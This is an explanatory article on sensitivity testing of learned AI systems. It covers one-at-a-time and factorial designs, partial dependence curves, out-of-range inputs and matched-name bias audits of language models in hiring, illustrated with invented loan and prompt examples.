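# Sensitivity testing of learned AI systems with perturbed and out-of-range inputs

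## What does a sensitivity test of a learned system measure?

A sensitivity test deliberately changes a system's inputs and records how its outputs change. The system can be almost anything with inputs and outputs, such as a climate simulator or a sales forecast. A learned system is a program that learns its behaviour from data, such as a credit-scoring model, an image classifier, a recent weather model or a chatbot built on a large language model. Testers use sensitivity tests to find out which inputs an output depends on, to check that irrelevant changes do not affect it, and to look for faults. The wider field is called sensitivity analysis. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, defines it as the study of how a system's inputs relate to its outputs and influence them.

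The tester can treat the trained system as a function f that takes an input x and returns an output y = f(x). The input x is a row of numbers for a credit model, a grid of pixel values for an image classifier, and the text of a prompt for a language model. After training, f is fixed, and the tester can evaluate it on any input. A sensitivity test therefore measures a property of f over the inputs the tester chose, not how closely f matches the world.

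Take a lender whose model predicts the chance, in per cent, that an applicant will default. It has three inputs: age a in years, time in employment e in years, and debt ratio d, the share of income that goes on repayments. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that training produced this function:

f(a, e, d) = 12 − 0.05a − 0.2e + 100 · max(0, d − 0.4)

The last term is zero until repayments pass 40% of income. After that, each further 1% of income adds one percentage point. Suppose also that the training data covered applicants aged 20 to 65, with 0 to 40 years of employment and debt ratios from 0.1 to 0.6. People test real models because they are rarely this easy to read.

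### What the tester fixes in advance

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistics of designed experiments. O'Brien (2025), writing for military evaluators, applies it to language models in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*. A factor is an input, or a feature of an input, that the tester changes on purpose, and a level is one of the values a factor takes in the test. Text has no columns to vary, so testers vary its features instead. For prompts, O'Brien suggests factors such as the number of typing errors, the use of jargon and the presence of a false supposition.

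| Component | What the tester decides | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Which inputs to change | Debt ratio and employment; age stays at 40 |
| Levels or ranges | Which values each factor takes | Debt ratio at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, or anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Baseline | The input from which changes start and with which the tester compares outputs | a = 40, e = 10, d = 0.30, with a predicted risk of 8% |
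| Input distribution | The probabilities with which the test draws input values, including their dependence on one another | Rows from past applications, or independent draws from each range |
| Output measure | The quantity to record | The predicted risk, or the decision to lend |
| Repeats | The number of runs at each input | One, because f always returns the same number |

Each of these choices can change the result. For example, the choice of output measure matters if the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 10%. Increasing the debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.41 raises the risk from 8% to 9%, but the decision doesn't change until the ratio passes 0.42. The tester will therefore report an effect if they record risk, but not if they record only decisions. Razavi and colleagues similarly note that the inputs that drive typical outputs may not be the ones that drive rare, dangerous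 ones.

The result also depends on the size of the change. From the baseline, a step of 0.01 in the debt ratio has no effect, while a step of 0.20 adds ten points. Razavi and colleagues remark that analysts generally overlook this dependence, even though it can be profound. One way to choose the range is to take it from the data. *Impact Range Assessment (IRA)* (You, Tulpan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a regression model's predictions respond to each input across that input's observed range. The measure then depends on the extremes of the data set, so a single outlier can widen the range and change the score.

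There are three broad ways to arrange the runs. A one-at-a-time test changes a single factor while all others stay at the baseline. A factorial design runs all combinations of the chosen levels, or a planned fraction of them, to estimate main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average change in output when one factor changes, taken over the levels of the others. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several factors and the sum of their separate effects. Using only a fraction of the combinations requires fewer runs but risks aliasing, where two effects are mixed and cannot be estimated separately. Global methods vary all factors together by drawing whole inputs from the input distribution.

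The choice between them often depends on how many runs are possible. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, advise analysts to settle first how many runs they can do, then whether the inputs can vary independently, and only then what kind of information they want. With language models, the number of runs soon becomes a limit. O'Brien warns that even a simple system built around one has more candidate factors than anyone could test.

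### Local and global sensitivity

Local sensitivity is how much the output responds to changes around one input. At the loan baseline, an extra year of employment lowers the predicted risk by 0.2 percentage points, an extra year of age lowers it by 0.05 points, and a small change in the debt ratio has no effect. A local test there would rank employment first and treat debt as irrelevant. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.50, the same test would show that the predicted risk changes by one percentage point for every 0.01 change in the debt ratio, far more than a one-year change in employment or age can produce.

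Global sensitivity is how the output responds as all factors vary over a stated range or distribution. Across the ranges in the training data, the debt ratio can move the prediction by 20 points, employment by 8 and age by 2.25. This ranking differs from the local one because it describes the function across the whole pool rather than near a single applicant. A lender deciding which documents to verify for everybody needs the global result, while an applicant who wants to know what would change their own prediction needs the local one.

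A global result depends on the distribution of the inputs. Francom and Nachtsheim note that global methods generally require the analyst to specify a probability distribution over the inputs, whereas local methods do not. Suppose the lender turns away everyone with a debt ratio above 0.40 before the model runs. The debt ratio then has no effect, global or local, over the remaining applicants, although f is the same function as before. Any global figure is therefore incomplete without its distribution, including the two most common, the first-order index (the share of output variance due to one factor acting alone) and the total index (the share due to that factor, alone and through all its interactions).

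Sources differ somewhat in how they distinguish local from global sensitivity analysis. *Definition of Term*, in the mogp-emulator software documentation, separates them by the size of the perturbation, which is minuscule in local analysis and larger in global analysis. By that definition, a large one-at-a-time step from a baseline can seem global. It is safer to classify a test by where its inputs lie, because a test that starts from one applicant explores only the area around that applicant, however large the step.

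### Ordinary changes, implausible combinations and out-of-range inputs

Changing the baseline applicant's employment from 10 years to 12 lowers the predicted risk from 8% to 7.6%. This is an ordinary change because the lender's files include many people like both versions of the applicant.

Setting age to 22 and employment to 30 years creates an implausible combination, which is a set of values that are each ordinary but do not occur together. The files include many 22-year-olds and many people who have worked for 30 years, but nobody who is both, since that person would have started work eight years before birth. The function still returns 4.9%, an ordinary value that does not reveal the problem with the input.

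An out-of-range input has at least one value outside the range of the training data. For example, a debt ratio of 1.5, with age and employment at the baseline, produces a predicted risk of 118%. This is visibly wrong because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Many real models limit their outputs to between 0 and 100%, so the same input would produce a plausible figure and the failure would be hidden.

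Both cases involve extrapolation, which is prediction where there is little or no training data. A check on each column's minimum and maximum catches the debt ratio of 1.5 but misses the 22-year-old, whose values are impossible only in combination.

### How learned systems differ from simulators

Sensitivity analysis developed around simulators, programs that use equations to compute the behaviour of a physical or economic system. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, give the examples of airflow over an aircraft wing, gas combustion in a flame and nuclear reactor safety. If an engineer enters an unusual combination of wind speed and wing angle, the equations of airflow still apply, and the result still gives some information about wings.

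A learned system offers no such assurance, because training constrains f where there were data and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) write in *Position Paper* that an analyst can in good faith query a process-based model anywhere in its input space, but that a learned model typically comes from data with dependent inputs, so large parts of the space held few or no training cases. Predictions in those parts do not reflect any process that generated data. A tester can query the model at any input without controlling how much evidence supports the output.

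The inputs in such data usually depend on one another. Age and employment rise together, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the words of a sentence constrain one another. There are also far more inputs than in the loan case. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Razavi and colleagues describe the older field's methods for constrained and correlated inputs as "still embryonic".

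They also point to a difference inside the system. In a conventional model of a river basin, one equation may describe how soil stores and releases water, and an analyst can vary that equation's parameters separately. In a neural network trained for the same job, there may be no identifiable group of neurons that represents the soil. Even if there is one, retraining from a different starting point may move that function to a different group. The network's parameters are therefore poor factors to vary, which is one reason tests of learned systems so often vary the inputs instead.

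The last difference is randomness in the output, which applies mainly to language models. Most simulators are deterministic. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) describes many computer experiments as giving identical results when the code is rerun with the same inputs, so a second run wastes money. A fixed credit model usually behaves the same way. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so identical prompts can produce different answers.

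When a system's output varies between runs on the same input, a tester needs repeated runs to distinguish the effect of a perturbation from chance. Suppose a lender uses a language model to score written applications from 0 to 100, and repeated runs on one application have a standard deviation s of 4 points. The tester adds a typing error, and the score drops by 5 points. With n independent runs of each version and the same standard deviation for both, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s√(2/n). For one run of each, that is 5.7 points, which is larger than the observed drop. For 25 runs of each, it is 1.1 points, and an average drop of 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

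O'Brien therefore lists consistency under repeated, identical prompts as a separate property to measure. Some variation is harmless, because a long document has many acceptable summaries. Variation is a concern when some of the answers are acceptable and others are not.

### What the output ought to do

So far, a sensitivity test only describes how a system's output responds to a change in its input. To decide whether the system passed or failed, the tester also needs an expected response, which is how the output should behave under that change. There are three kinds of expected response.

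- The output should stay the same. Changing an applicant's reference number should not alter the predicted risk. For language models the usual case is a meaning-preserving change, a change to a prompt that should leave the correct answer as it was. O’Brien proposes pairs of test items that are identical except for a typing error.
- It should move in a known direction. Other things equal, heavier debts should not reduce the predicted risk of default.
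- It should move by a known amount. If a model predicts the total interest on a loan with a fixed rate and term, doubling the sum borrowed should double the prediction.

Specifying exactly how much the output should change gives the most demanding test, but this is also the hardest to do because it requires a law or an accounting identity. Specifying only the direction of the change requires just some knowledge of the subject, but the test is much easier to pass. For example, a model would pass if its risk estimate rose by a thousandth of a point when debts doubled.

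None of these expectations can come from f itself. Practitioners have long used them informally. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an introduction from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists searching for errors in a model "by encountering unexpected relationships between inputs and outputs" as one purpose of the method, and a relationship can be unexpected only to someone who expected something else. That expectation may itself be wrong. If a bank used to lend to heavily indebted applicants only when it knew them well, its records may show fewer defaults among them. A model that follows those records will break the directional rule but predict the bank's past defaults quite accurately. A violation shows that the model and the expectation conflict, and someone still has to find out which of the two to correct.

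### Uncertainty analysis and accuracy testing

Sensitivity analysis is easily confused with uncertainty analysis. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain an output is, while sensitivity analysis identifies the inputs that drive that uncertainty. Suppose the lender knows only that a 40-year-old applicant's debt ratio is between 0.35 and 0.45 and that the applicant has been employed for between 8 and 12 years. Uncertainty analysis runs these ranges through the model and gives a predicted risk between 7.6% and 13.4%. Sensitivity analysis attributes 5 of the 5.8 percentage points between those limits to the debt ratio and 0.8 to employment, so the lender should check the debts first. The Joint Research Centre recommends doing both analyses together. It defines sensitivity analysis narrowly, as apportioning output uncertainty to uncertain inputs. Razavi and colleagues' wider definition also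 covers inputs that the tester knows exactly and changes out of curiosity or suspicion.

Accuracy testing compares outputs with the truth. If the model assigns a default risk of 8% to each of a thousand applicants, about eighty of them should default, and checking this requires records of who did. A sensitivity test needs no such records, so it is easier to run and can be used on inputs for which nobody knows the right answer. However, passing it is no evidence that the model is accurate. A model that assigned 8% to everyone would be perfectly stable, but it would be useless to a lender because it couldn't distinguish between applicants.

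A model's accuracy also doesn't show that the explanations people draw from it are reliable. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) ran a large stability study of popular interpretation methods on tabular data. They found that the interpretations were frequently unstable, and notably less stable than the predictions. They also found no association between prediction accuracy and interpretation stability. Their result concerns the stability of explanations, not of outputs.

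### From field plots to machine learning

The designs originated in agriculture. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher worked at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. Two plots there could receive the same treatment and give different yields because the ground differed. *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) was a first attempt to set out rational principles for such trials. In a later note on the paper, Fisher named two aims, greater precision and a valid estimate of error, and said that experimenters had somewhat confused them. His book on the design of experiments followed in 1935.

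In the 1970s and 1980s, according to Razavi and colleagues, modellers began to vary the inputs of simulation programs much as agronomists had varied fertiliser, and sensitivity analysis took shape as a field. Since a deterministic program has no plot-to-plot noise, there was no need to repeat a run with the same inputs, but a single run could take a great deal of computing. Sacks and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical predictor that needed little computing to a limited number of runs, and chose the inputs of those runs to make the predictor efficient. The predictor also estimated its own uncertainty. Analysts now call this kind of predictor an emulator. A parallel line of work divided the variance of the output among the inputs, and the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol’ gave it its full framework in 1993.

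Researchers soon began to study the sensitivity of learned models too. Razavi and colleagues cite work from 1995 onwards that applied one-at-a-time tests and partial derivatives to neural networks. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so tests of them again need the valid estimate of error that Fisher demanded.

Machine learning meanwhile built up a literature of its own on explaining models, under the name of interpretable machine learning. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that this literature is a form of sensitivity analysis and that it partly rediscovered older work without crediting it. Their historical examples are specific:

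- Partial dependence, a machine-learning method of 2001 that plots the average prediction as one input moves, redevelops an approach from the decomposition of functions that Hoeffding published in 1948 and that underlies Sobol’s indices.
- Ablation analysis, which alters a program's settings step by step to see which of them matter, closely resembles one-at-a-time testing.
- Grouping inputs before scoring their importance became a topic in machine learning only recently, decades after sensitivity analysts had taken it up.

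Scholbeck and colleagues also formally describe machine learning as a chain of functions. One function takes data and settings and returns a trained model, another takes settings and returns an estimate of the model's error, and a third takes the trained model and some data and returns an explanation. On this view, every interpretation method computes how the output of some function in the chain responds to one of its inputs. An analyst can therefore apply any sensitivity method to any function in the chain, for instance to measure how much an explanation changes when the settings of the explanation method change.

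If sensitivity analysis is the study of how inputs influence outputs, then nearly any explanation of a model counts as sensitivity analysis by definition, so the formal half of the argument may prove little. The historical half is stronger, and so is the practical complaint that goes with it. Sensitivity analysts distinguish ranking the most influential factors from finding factors that can safely stay fixed, and they match a measure to each task. Scholbeck and colleagues object that in machine learning the method usually determines what "importance" means, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared. Researchers still tend to treat sensitivity analysis as separate from feature importance. The survey *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists the two as different techniques, and You and colleagues present their range-based measure as a complement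 to importance scores.

Scholbeck and colleagues also consider an objection that applies to every test with artificial inputs, which is that extrapolation does no harm when the aim is to diagnose the model, because the output for the impossible 22-year-old is still what f returns. They grant that this has some justification, but question the value of a model and its explanations if the model reflects nothing real. For at least some methods, they suggest computing effects only where training data are dense.

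Sensitivity analysis has also borrowed from machine learning. Scholbeck and colleagues write that machine learning has developed interpretation methods that can handle correlated inputs, an area in which sensitivity analysis was still immature, and they expected machine learning's plots to be useful for other kinds of models. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025), for example, applies a plot from interpretable machine learning to engineering design. The plot shows how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies.

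## What can be learned by changing one input at a time?

In a one-at-a-time test, the tester runs the system at a baseline, changes one factor, records the new output, restores the factor and moves on to the next. Testing k factors with one change each takes k + 1 runs, so the three-input loan model needs four. If the system always returns the same output for the same input, any difference from the baseline must come from the factor that changed. This makes the results easy to interpret, but they miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together.

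### Finite differences, gradients and curves

The simplest form is the finite difference. The tester moves factor i by a step h and divides the change in output by the step:

D_i = [f(x_1, …, x_i + h, …, x_k) − f(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_k)] / h

The loan baseline is an applicant aged 40 with 10 years of employment, a debt ratio of 0.30 and a predicted risk of 8%. Five more years of employment lower the risk by one point, so D is −0.2 points per year. Raising the debt ratio by 0.20 adds ten points, or an average of 0.5 points for each 0.01. The increase is uneven, since the risk stays at 8% for the first half of the step and then rises by one point for each 0.01.

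As h shrinks towards zero, the finite difference approaches the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, which is the slope of the function at the baseline. The list of all k partial derivatives is the gradient. At the loan baseline, the partial derivatives are −0.05 for age, −0.2 for employment and 0 for the debt ratio.

For a neural network, standard software can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Finite differences would take some 150,000 runs for a small colour image. But gradients are useless for some other learned systems. A model made of decision trees compares inputs with thresholds, so its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, however strongly its predictions depend on the inputs. Text can't be changed by infinitely small amounts, so people who test prompts make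 discrete changes, such as replacing a word.

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant that sets a factor to its maximum and then its minimum, and divides the difference in output by the width of the range. For the debt ratio, this gives (28 − 8) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 40 points per unit, or 0.4 points per 0.01, although the true slope is always either 0 or 1 point per 0.01. The measure can also miss an effect completely. If a car insurer's model predicts equally high claims for the youngest and oldest drivers and low claims in between, the measure for age is zero because the output is the same at both ends of the range.

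To avoid this, the tester can record the output at many values across the range and plot the curve. For the debt ratio, the curve is flat at 8% up to 0.40 and then climbs to 28% at 0.60. If each of k inputs takes m values, including the baseline, the test takes 1 + k(m − 1) runs. Eleven values for each of the three loan inputs would take 31 runs.

The usual charts lose some of this information. A tornado diagram draws one bar per factor from two output values, so it cannot show a non-linear relationship (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026, *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*). A spider diagram uses more values but changes every factor by the same percentages, which Kozlova and Yeomans consider rarely realistic.

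### Individual and average curves

All of these results depend on the baseline. With a data set at hand, a tester can instead draw one curve for every row. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction for one row as a single factor takes a series of values v and the row's other values stay fixed:

ICE_r(v) = f(row r with factor j set to v)

A partial dependence plot is the average of these curves over all n rows:

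PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ ICE_r(v)

Suppose the lender's file held only two people. Applicant A is the baseline applicant, and applicant B is 60 and has worked for 30 years. As the debt ratio changes, the model predicts these risks:

| Debt ratio | ICE curve of A | ICE curve of B | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
| 0.40 | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 13% | 15.5% |
| 0.60 | 28% | 23% | 25.5% |

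The two curves are parallel because in this model the debt ratio adds the same amount to everyone's risk. The average therefore has the same shape as each individual curve and hides only the difference in height. Curves that are not parallel indicate that another input changes the effect of this one.

Partial dependence repeats a one-at-a-time test from every row and averages the results. It describes the model over a whole data set rather than around one baseline, and it takes one run for each row at each tested value, or n × m runs. The Morris method, a global method, also changes one input at a time from many starting points. One-at-a-time and partial dependence curves can both pair a row with a value that never occurs alongside its other values, such as 40 years of employment for a 40-year-old. A later section covers this problem.

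### A function on which the test finds nothing

The function f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 · x_2, where both inputs run from −1 to 1, has an output of 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The output stays 0 if the tester changes only x_1 or only x_2. The partial derivatives are x_2 and x_1, so the gradient at the baseline is also (0, 0). A tester who relied on finite differences, the gradient or curves from this baseline would conclude that neither input has any effect, even though the output is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1).

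The baseline in this example is an ordinary choice. It is the midpoint of both ranges, where many analysts would start, and developers of learned systems often rescale inputs so that the average of each is zero.

The test does better from a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.25, but it still misses part of the effect. Raising either input to 1 gives 0.5, a gain of 0.25, so the separate gains add up to 0.5. Raising both gives 1, a gain of 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the interaction, and no test that changes one input at a time from a single baseline can measure it.

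ICE curves show that the effect of x_1 depends on x_2, which a partial dependence plot can hide. The ICE curve for x_1 is a line with slope 0.8 for a row with x_2 = 0.8, and slope −0.8 for a row with x_2 = −0.8. If the values of x_2 are spread evenly around zero, the slopes average to zero and the partial dependence plot is a flat line. The individual curves are therefore worth drawing along with their average.

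Models often multiply one input by another. Kozlova and Yeomans give the example of price times quantity, which appears throughout models of investment. At a price of 10 and a quantity of 100, revenue is 1,000. Raising either one by 10% adds 100, and raising both adds 210, so the interaction adds only 10. Doubling either one adds 1,000, while doubling both adds 3,000, so the interaction accounts for a third of the increase. Small steps can therefore make a model look additive even when its inputs interact.

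Changing one input may leave the output unchanged for several reasons. For example, the input may interact with another, or a second input may carry the same information. A later section discusses inputs that carry the same information.

### How much of the input space the test reaches

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a general geometric argument against changing one input at a time, which they hoped would be "convincing and possibly definitive".

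The argument rescales every factor so that its range has length 1, and puts the baseline in the middle. The possible inputs then fill a square if there are two factors, a cube if there are three, and a higher-dimensional cube if there are more. A one-at-a-time point differs from the baseline in a single coordinate, by at most ½, so its distance from the centre is at most ½. All such points therefore lie within a ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. The ball's share of the cube's volume is:

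V(k) = π^(k/2) / (2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, so that Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers n.

| Factors k | Ball's share of the volume | Distance from the centre to a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | π/4 ≈ 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 3 | π/6 ≈ 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 10 | π⁵/122,880 ≈ 0.0025 | 1.58 |

With ten factors, the corners are more than three times as far from the baseline as any point in the test. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that such a test leaves over 99.75% of the input space unexplored. They add that even this figure overstates the test's coverage, because the points lie only on ten lines that cross at the ball's centre, rather than filling the ball.

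The arithmetic is correct, but volume alone is a weak objection because any finite set of points has zero volume, including a random sample of the whole cube. The stronger part of the argument is that none of the points is near a corner, so a tester who sees only these points has no evidence about what happens there.

That is a proof of poor coverage. It does not prove that anything unusual happens in the unexplored region, which depends on the function. If the effects of the inputs add, the curves from a single baseline b determine the output everywhere:

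f(x) = f(b) + Σ [f(b with factor i set to x_i) − f(b)]

The loan model is of this kind. For an applicant aged 60 with 30 years of employment and a debt ratio of 0.50, the curves give 8 − 1 − 4 + 10 = 13%, which matches the formula for f even though no run in the test was close to that applicant. Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time tests only for linear models. This condition is right for gradients and two-point measures, but it is stricter than necessary for full curves. The loan model is not linear, because it has a bend, but its three curves still reproduce it.

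A tester seldom knows in advance whether the effects add. To check, the tester can change all the factors at once in one further run and compare the output with the sum above. For the product x_1 · x_2, the sum predicts 0 at (1, 1) but the function returns 1, so the factors interact. A match would not rule out interactions, since they can cancel at the chosen point.

The argument also assumes that the whole cube matters, which may be reasonable for a simulator whose inputs vary independently. For a learned system, some corners contain impossible inputs, such as the 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, and a test that reaches them is not obviously better.

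### How often modellers rely on it

Saltelli and colleagues also examined how often published work depends on one-at-a-time tests. They searched the Scopus database for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that a field's most cited papers set its standard. Some papers belonged to several areas, so the total was 324. They discarded 44 that contained neither kind of analysis or varied only one factor, leaving 280.

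For each paper, they recorded whether it included a sensitivity analysis and an uncertainty analysis, and whether each analysis varied factors one at a time or together. They also recorded whether the paper was mainly about a method or a model, and whether the model was linear. Their main finding is that 42% of the highly cited papers failed to explore the space of inputs properly.

The article's summary table gives different shares: 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global, and 25% unclear or with no sensitivity analysis. The 42% appears to leave out the last group. The article's counts by subject add up to 215 one-at-a-time and 297 global analyses, and 215 is 42% of that total, although papers that belong to several subjects count more than once. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a press note from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, gives a higher figure of 96%, but it was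 published before the team collected this sample.

Whether the 42% figure measures error depends on the models. The reviewers confirmed that the model was linear in 7% of papers, found it clearly non-linear in 61%, and could not tell in the rest. They calculate that over 20% of the papers would have used an inadequate method even if every unclear model were linear. Full curves would have been enough for any non-linear models that were additive, like the loan model. Some may have been, but the reviewers did not record this.

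Practice also differed between fields. More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why the simpler method persists, including a lack of statistical training and the habit of copying highly cited papers. Another is that a model is more likely to crash when many factors change at once, though they see this as a reason to use global methods because the crashes expose faults in the program.

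A later review by Kozlova and Yeomans found heavier reliance on the method in a narrower field, real options, a branch of investment analysis that values the freedom to delay, expand or abandon a project. Their search in June 2025 returned 193 journal articles that mentioned sensitivity analysis, of which 131 were within scope and available in full. Of those 131, 66% used one-at-a-time tests and 22% used tests that moved two factors together. Only four used global methods. Two-thirds varied between two and five inputs, so most papers left much of the model unexamined, whatever method they used. The search covered only papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in their abstracts or keywords, and most papers on real options don't.

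Both reviews show that researchers readily choose the method for models with many non-linear relationships. Neither review focused on learned systems, but these usually have many non-linear relationships too.

### Questions that concern one input

Changing one input at a time is still enough when the inputs' effects add together, or when only small changes around one case matter, as they do to an applicant who wants to lower their own predicted risk. It is also useful for finding faults, because if a single change produces an absurd output, the tester knows which input to investigate.

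Changing one input at a time is also the natural design when the question is about one attribute. Testing whether a hiring system treats applicants differently because of their names requires a matched pair, which is two applications that are identical except for the name. The decision is expected to stay the same, and any difference in qualifications would spoil the comparison.

Economists used the design on human employers long before anyone applied it to language models. In a 2004 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

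Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the exercise with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. In each prompt, they gave the model one advertisement and one candidate and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. To remove randomness, they set the models to always choose the most probable answer.

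Only pairs with different decisions carry information about a gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, the gap in callback rates is (b − c) / 24,024. To judge whether it could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which computes:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. These are the results for five of the models, with the last column calculated from their counts:

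| Model | b: only White name accepted | c: only Black name accepted | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

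GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names, and its χ² of about 186 means chance is not a credible explanation. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from the earlier generation in their sample.

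The last column matters as much as the gap. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, but it has almost no gap because the differences went both ways and cancelled, as the slopes of x_1 · x_2 did in the partial dependence plot. Some of these differences may be noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same input even at this setting. Running identical applications twice would show how many are noise.

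Averages can also hide how the effect of one attribute depends on another. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit with over 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. A test that changed only race and averaged over gender would have mixed the two effects.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found less than Gao and colleagues did. They sent five models 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Small effects remain possible, and the test could not rule out a penalty in the lending and triage rankings as large as earlier work had reported.

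They also found that the format of the question affects the results. When a model ranked four copies of one application under four names, it declared a tie every time. It did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not show whether the model treats races differently. When the applications also differed in quality, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. Gao and colleagues avoided both problems by showing one candidate per prompt.

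A name is also an imperfect stand-in for race, so a matched pair of names strictly measures the effect of the names. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names suggest social class too, and their design cannot separate race from class. The choice of signal can even change the conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses.

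Vohra and Ravikiran's work shows why the matching matters. In one additional test, they reworded the instructions, and Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale. They then found that the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

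## How do factorial designs find inputs that act together?

A factorial design can measure interactions because some of its runs change several factors at once.

### Main effects and interactions from four pass rates

Suppose a software team uses a language model to write code and records the percentage of test problems it solves. The team is considering two additions to the prompt. One asks for the code in JSON, a text format that other programs can read easily. The other is a persona, a line telling the model to answer as an expert programmer. The team tries all four combinations and gets these pass rates (the numbers are invented):

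| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| No JSON | 80% | 81% |
| JSON | 79% | 68% |

Compared with the plain prompt, JSON alone lowers the score by one point and the persona alone raises it by one. Someone who tested each change separately would add the two effects and predict 80% for the prompt with both. The actual score is 68%, 12 points lower.

A factorial analysis compares averages over the whole table:

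- Main effect of JSON: (79 + 68)/2 − (80 + 81)/2 = −7
- Main effect of the persona: (81 + 68)/2 − (80 + 79)/2 = −5
- Interaction: (80 + 68)/2 − (79 + 81)/2 = −6

The interaction is half the difference between JSON's effect with the persona and its effect without it. JSON lowers the pass rate by 13 points with the persona and by 1 point without it, so the interaction is (−13 − (−1)) / 2 = −6 points.

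The figures of 12 and 6 therefore describe the same result under different conventions. Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, a classic paper on two-level designs, calculate every effect by giving each run a plus or minus sign, adding up the signed outputs and dividing by half the number of runs. For the interaction, the signed sum is 80 − 79 − 81 + 68 = −12, and half the number of runs is 2, so the effect is −6. This method puts main effects and interactions on the same scale, with the same precision. But a team that wants to know how far the combined prompt falls short of the prediction needs the 12. A regression that codes the levels as −1 and +1 halves the effect again, to −3, so a reported interaction is hard to interpret unless the convention is stated.

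Main effects also need careful interpretation when factors interact. The −7 for JSON is the average of its effect without a persona (−1) and with one (−13), weighted equally. If only 10% of the team's prompts have a persona, the average effect of JSON in use is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−13) = −2.2 points.

### The cost of running every combination

With two levels per factor, k factors need 2^k runs, so three factors need 8 runs and ten need 1,024. With three levels per factor, ten factors need 59,049 runs. In the pass-rate example, each run tests the model on the entire set of problems.

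If outputs are noisy, a factorial design partly makes up for its extra runs, because every run contributes to every estimate. Box and Hunter give the variance of an estimated effect as 4σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one output and N is the number of runs. With three factors and eight runs, the variance is σ²/2. A one-at-a-time test of three factors has four different inputs and would need to run each four times, for a total of 16 runs, to match that precision. This comparison assumes that the factors do not interact, since otherwise the two tests measure different effects. A deterministic system has no noise to average out, so only the information about interactions justifies the extra runs.

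Ten two-level factors have 10 main effects, 45 two-way interactions and 968 interactions of three or more factors. Box and Hunter argue that the higher-order interactions are often negligible if the output varies smoothly or the levels have similar effects. A tester who accepts this can run a planned fraction of the 1,024 combinations.

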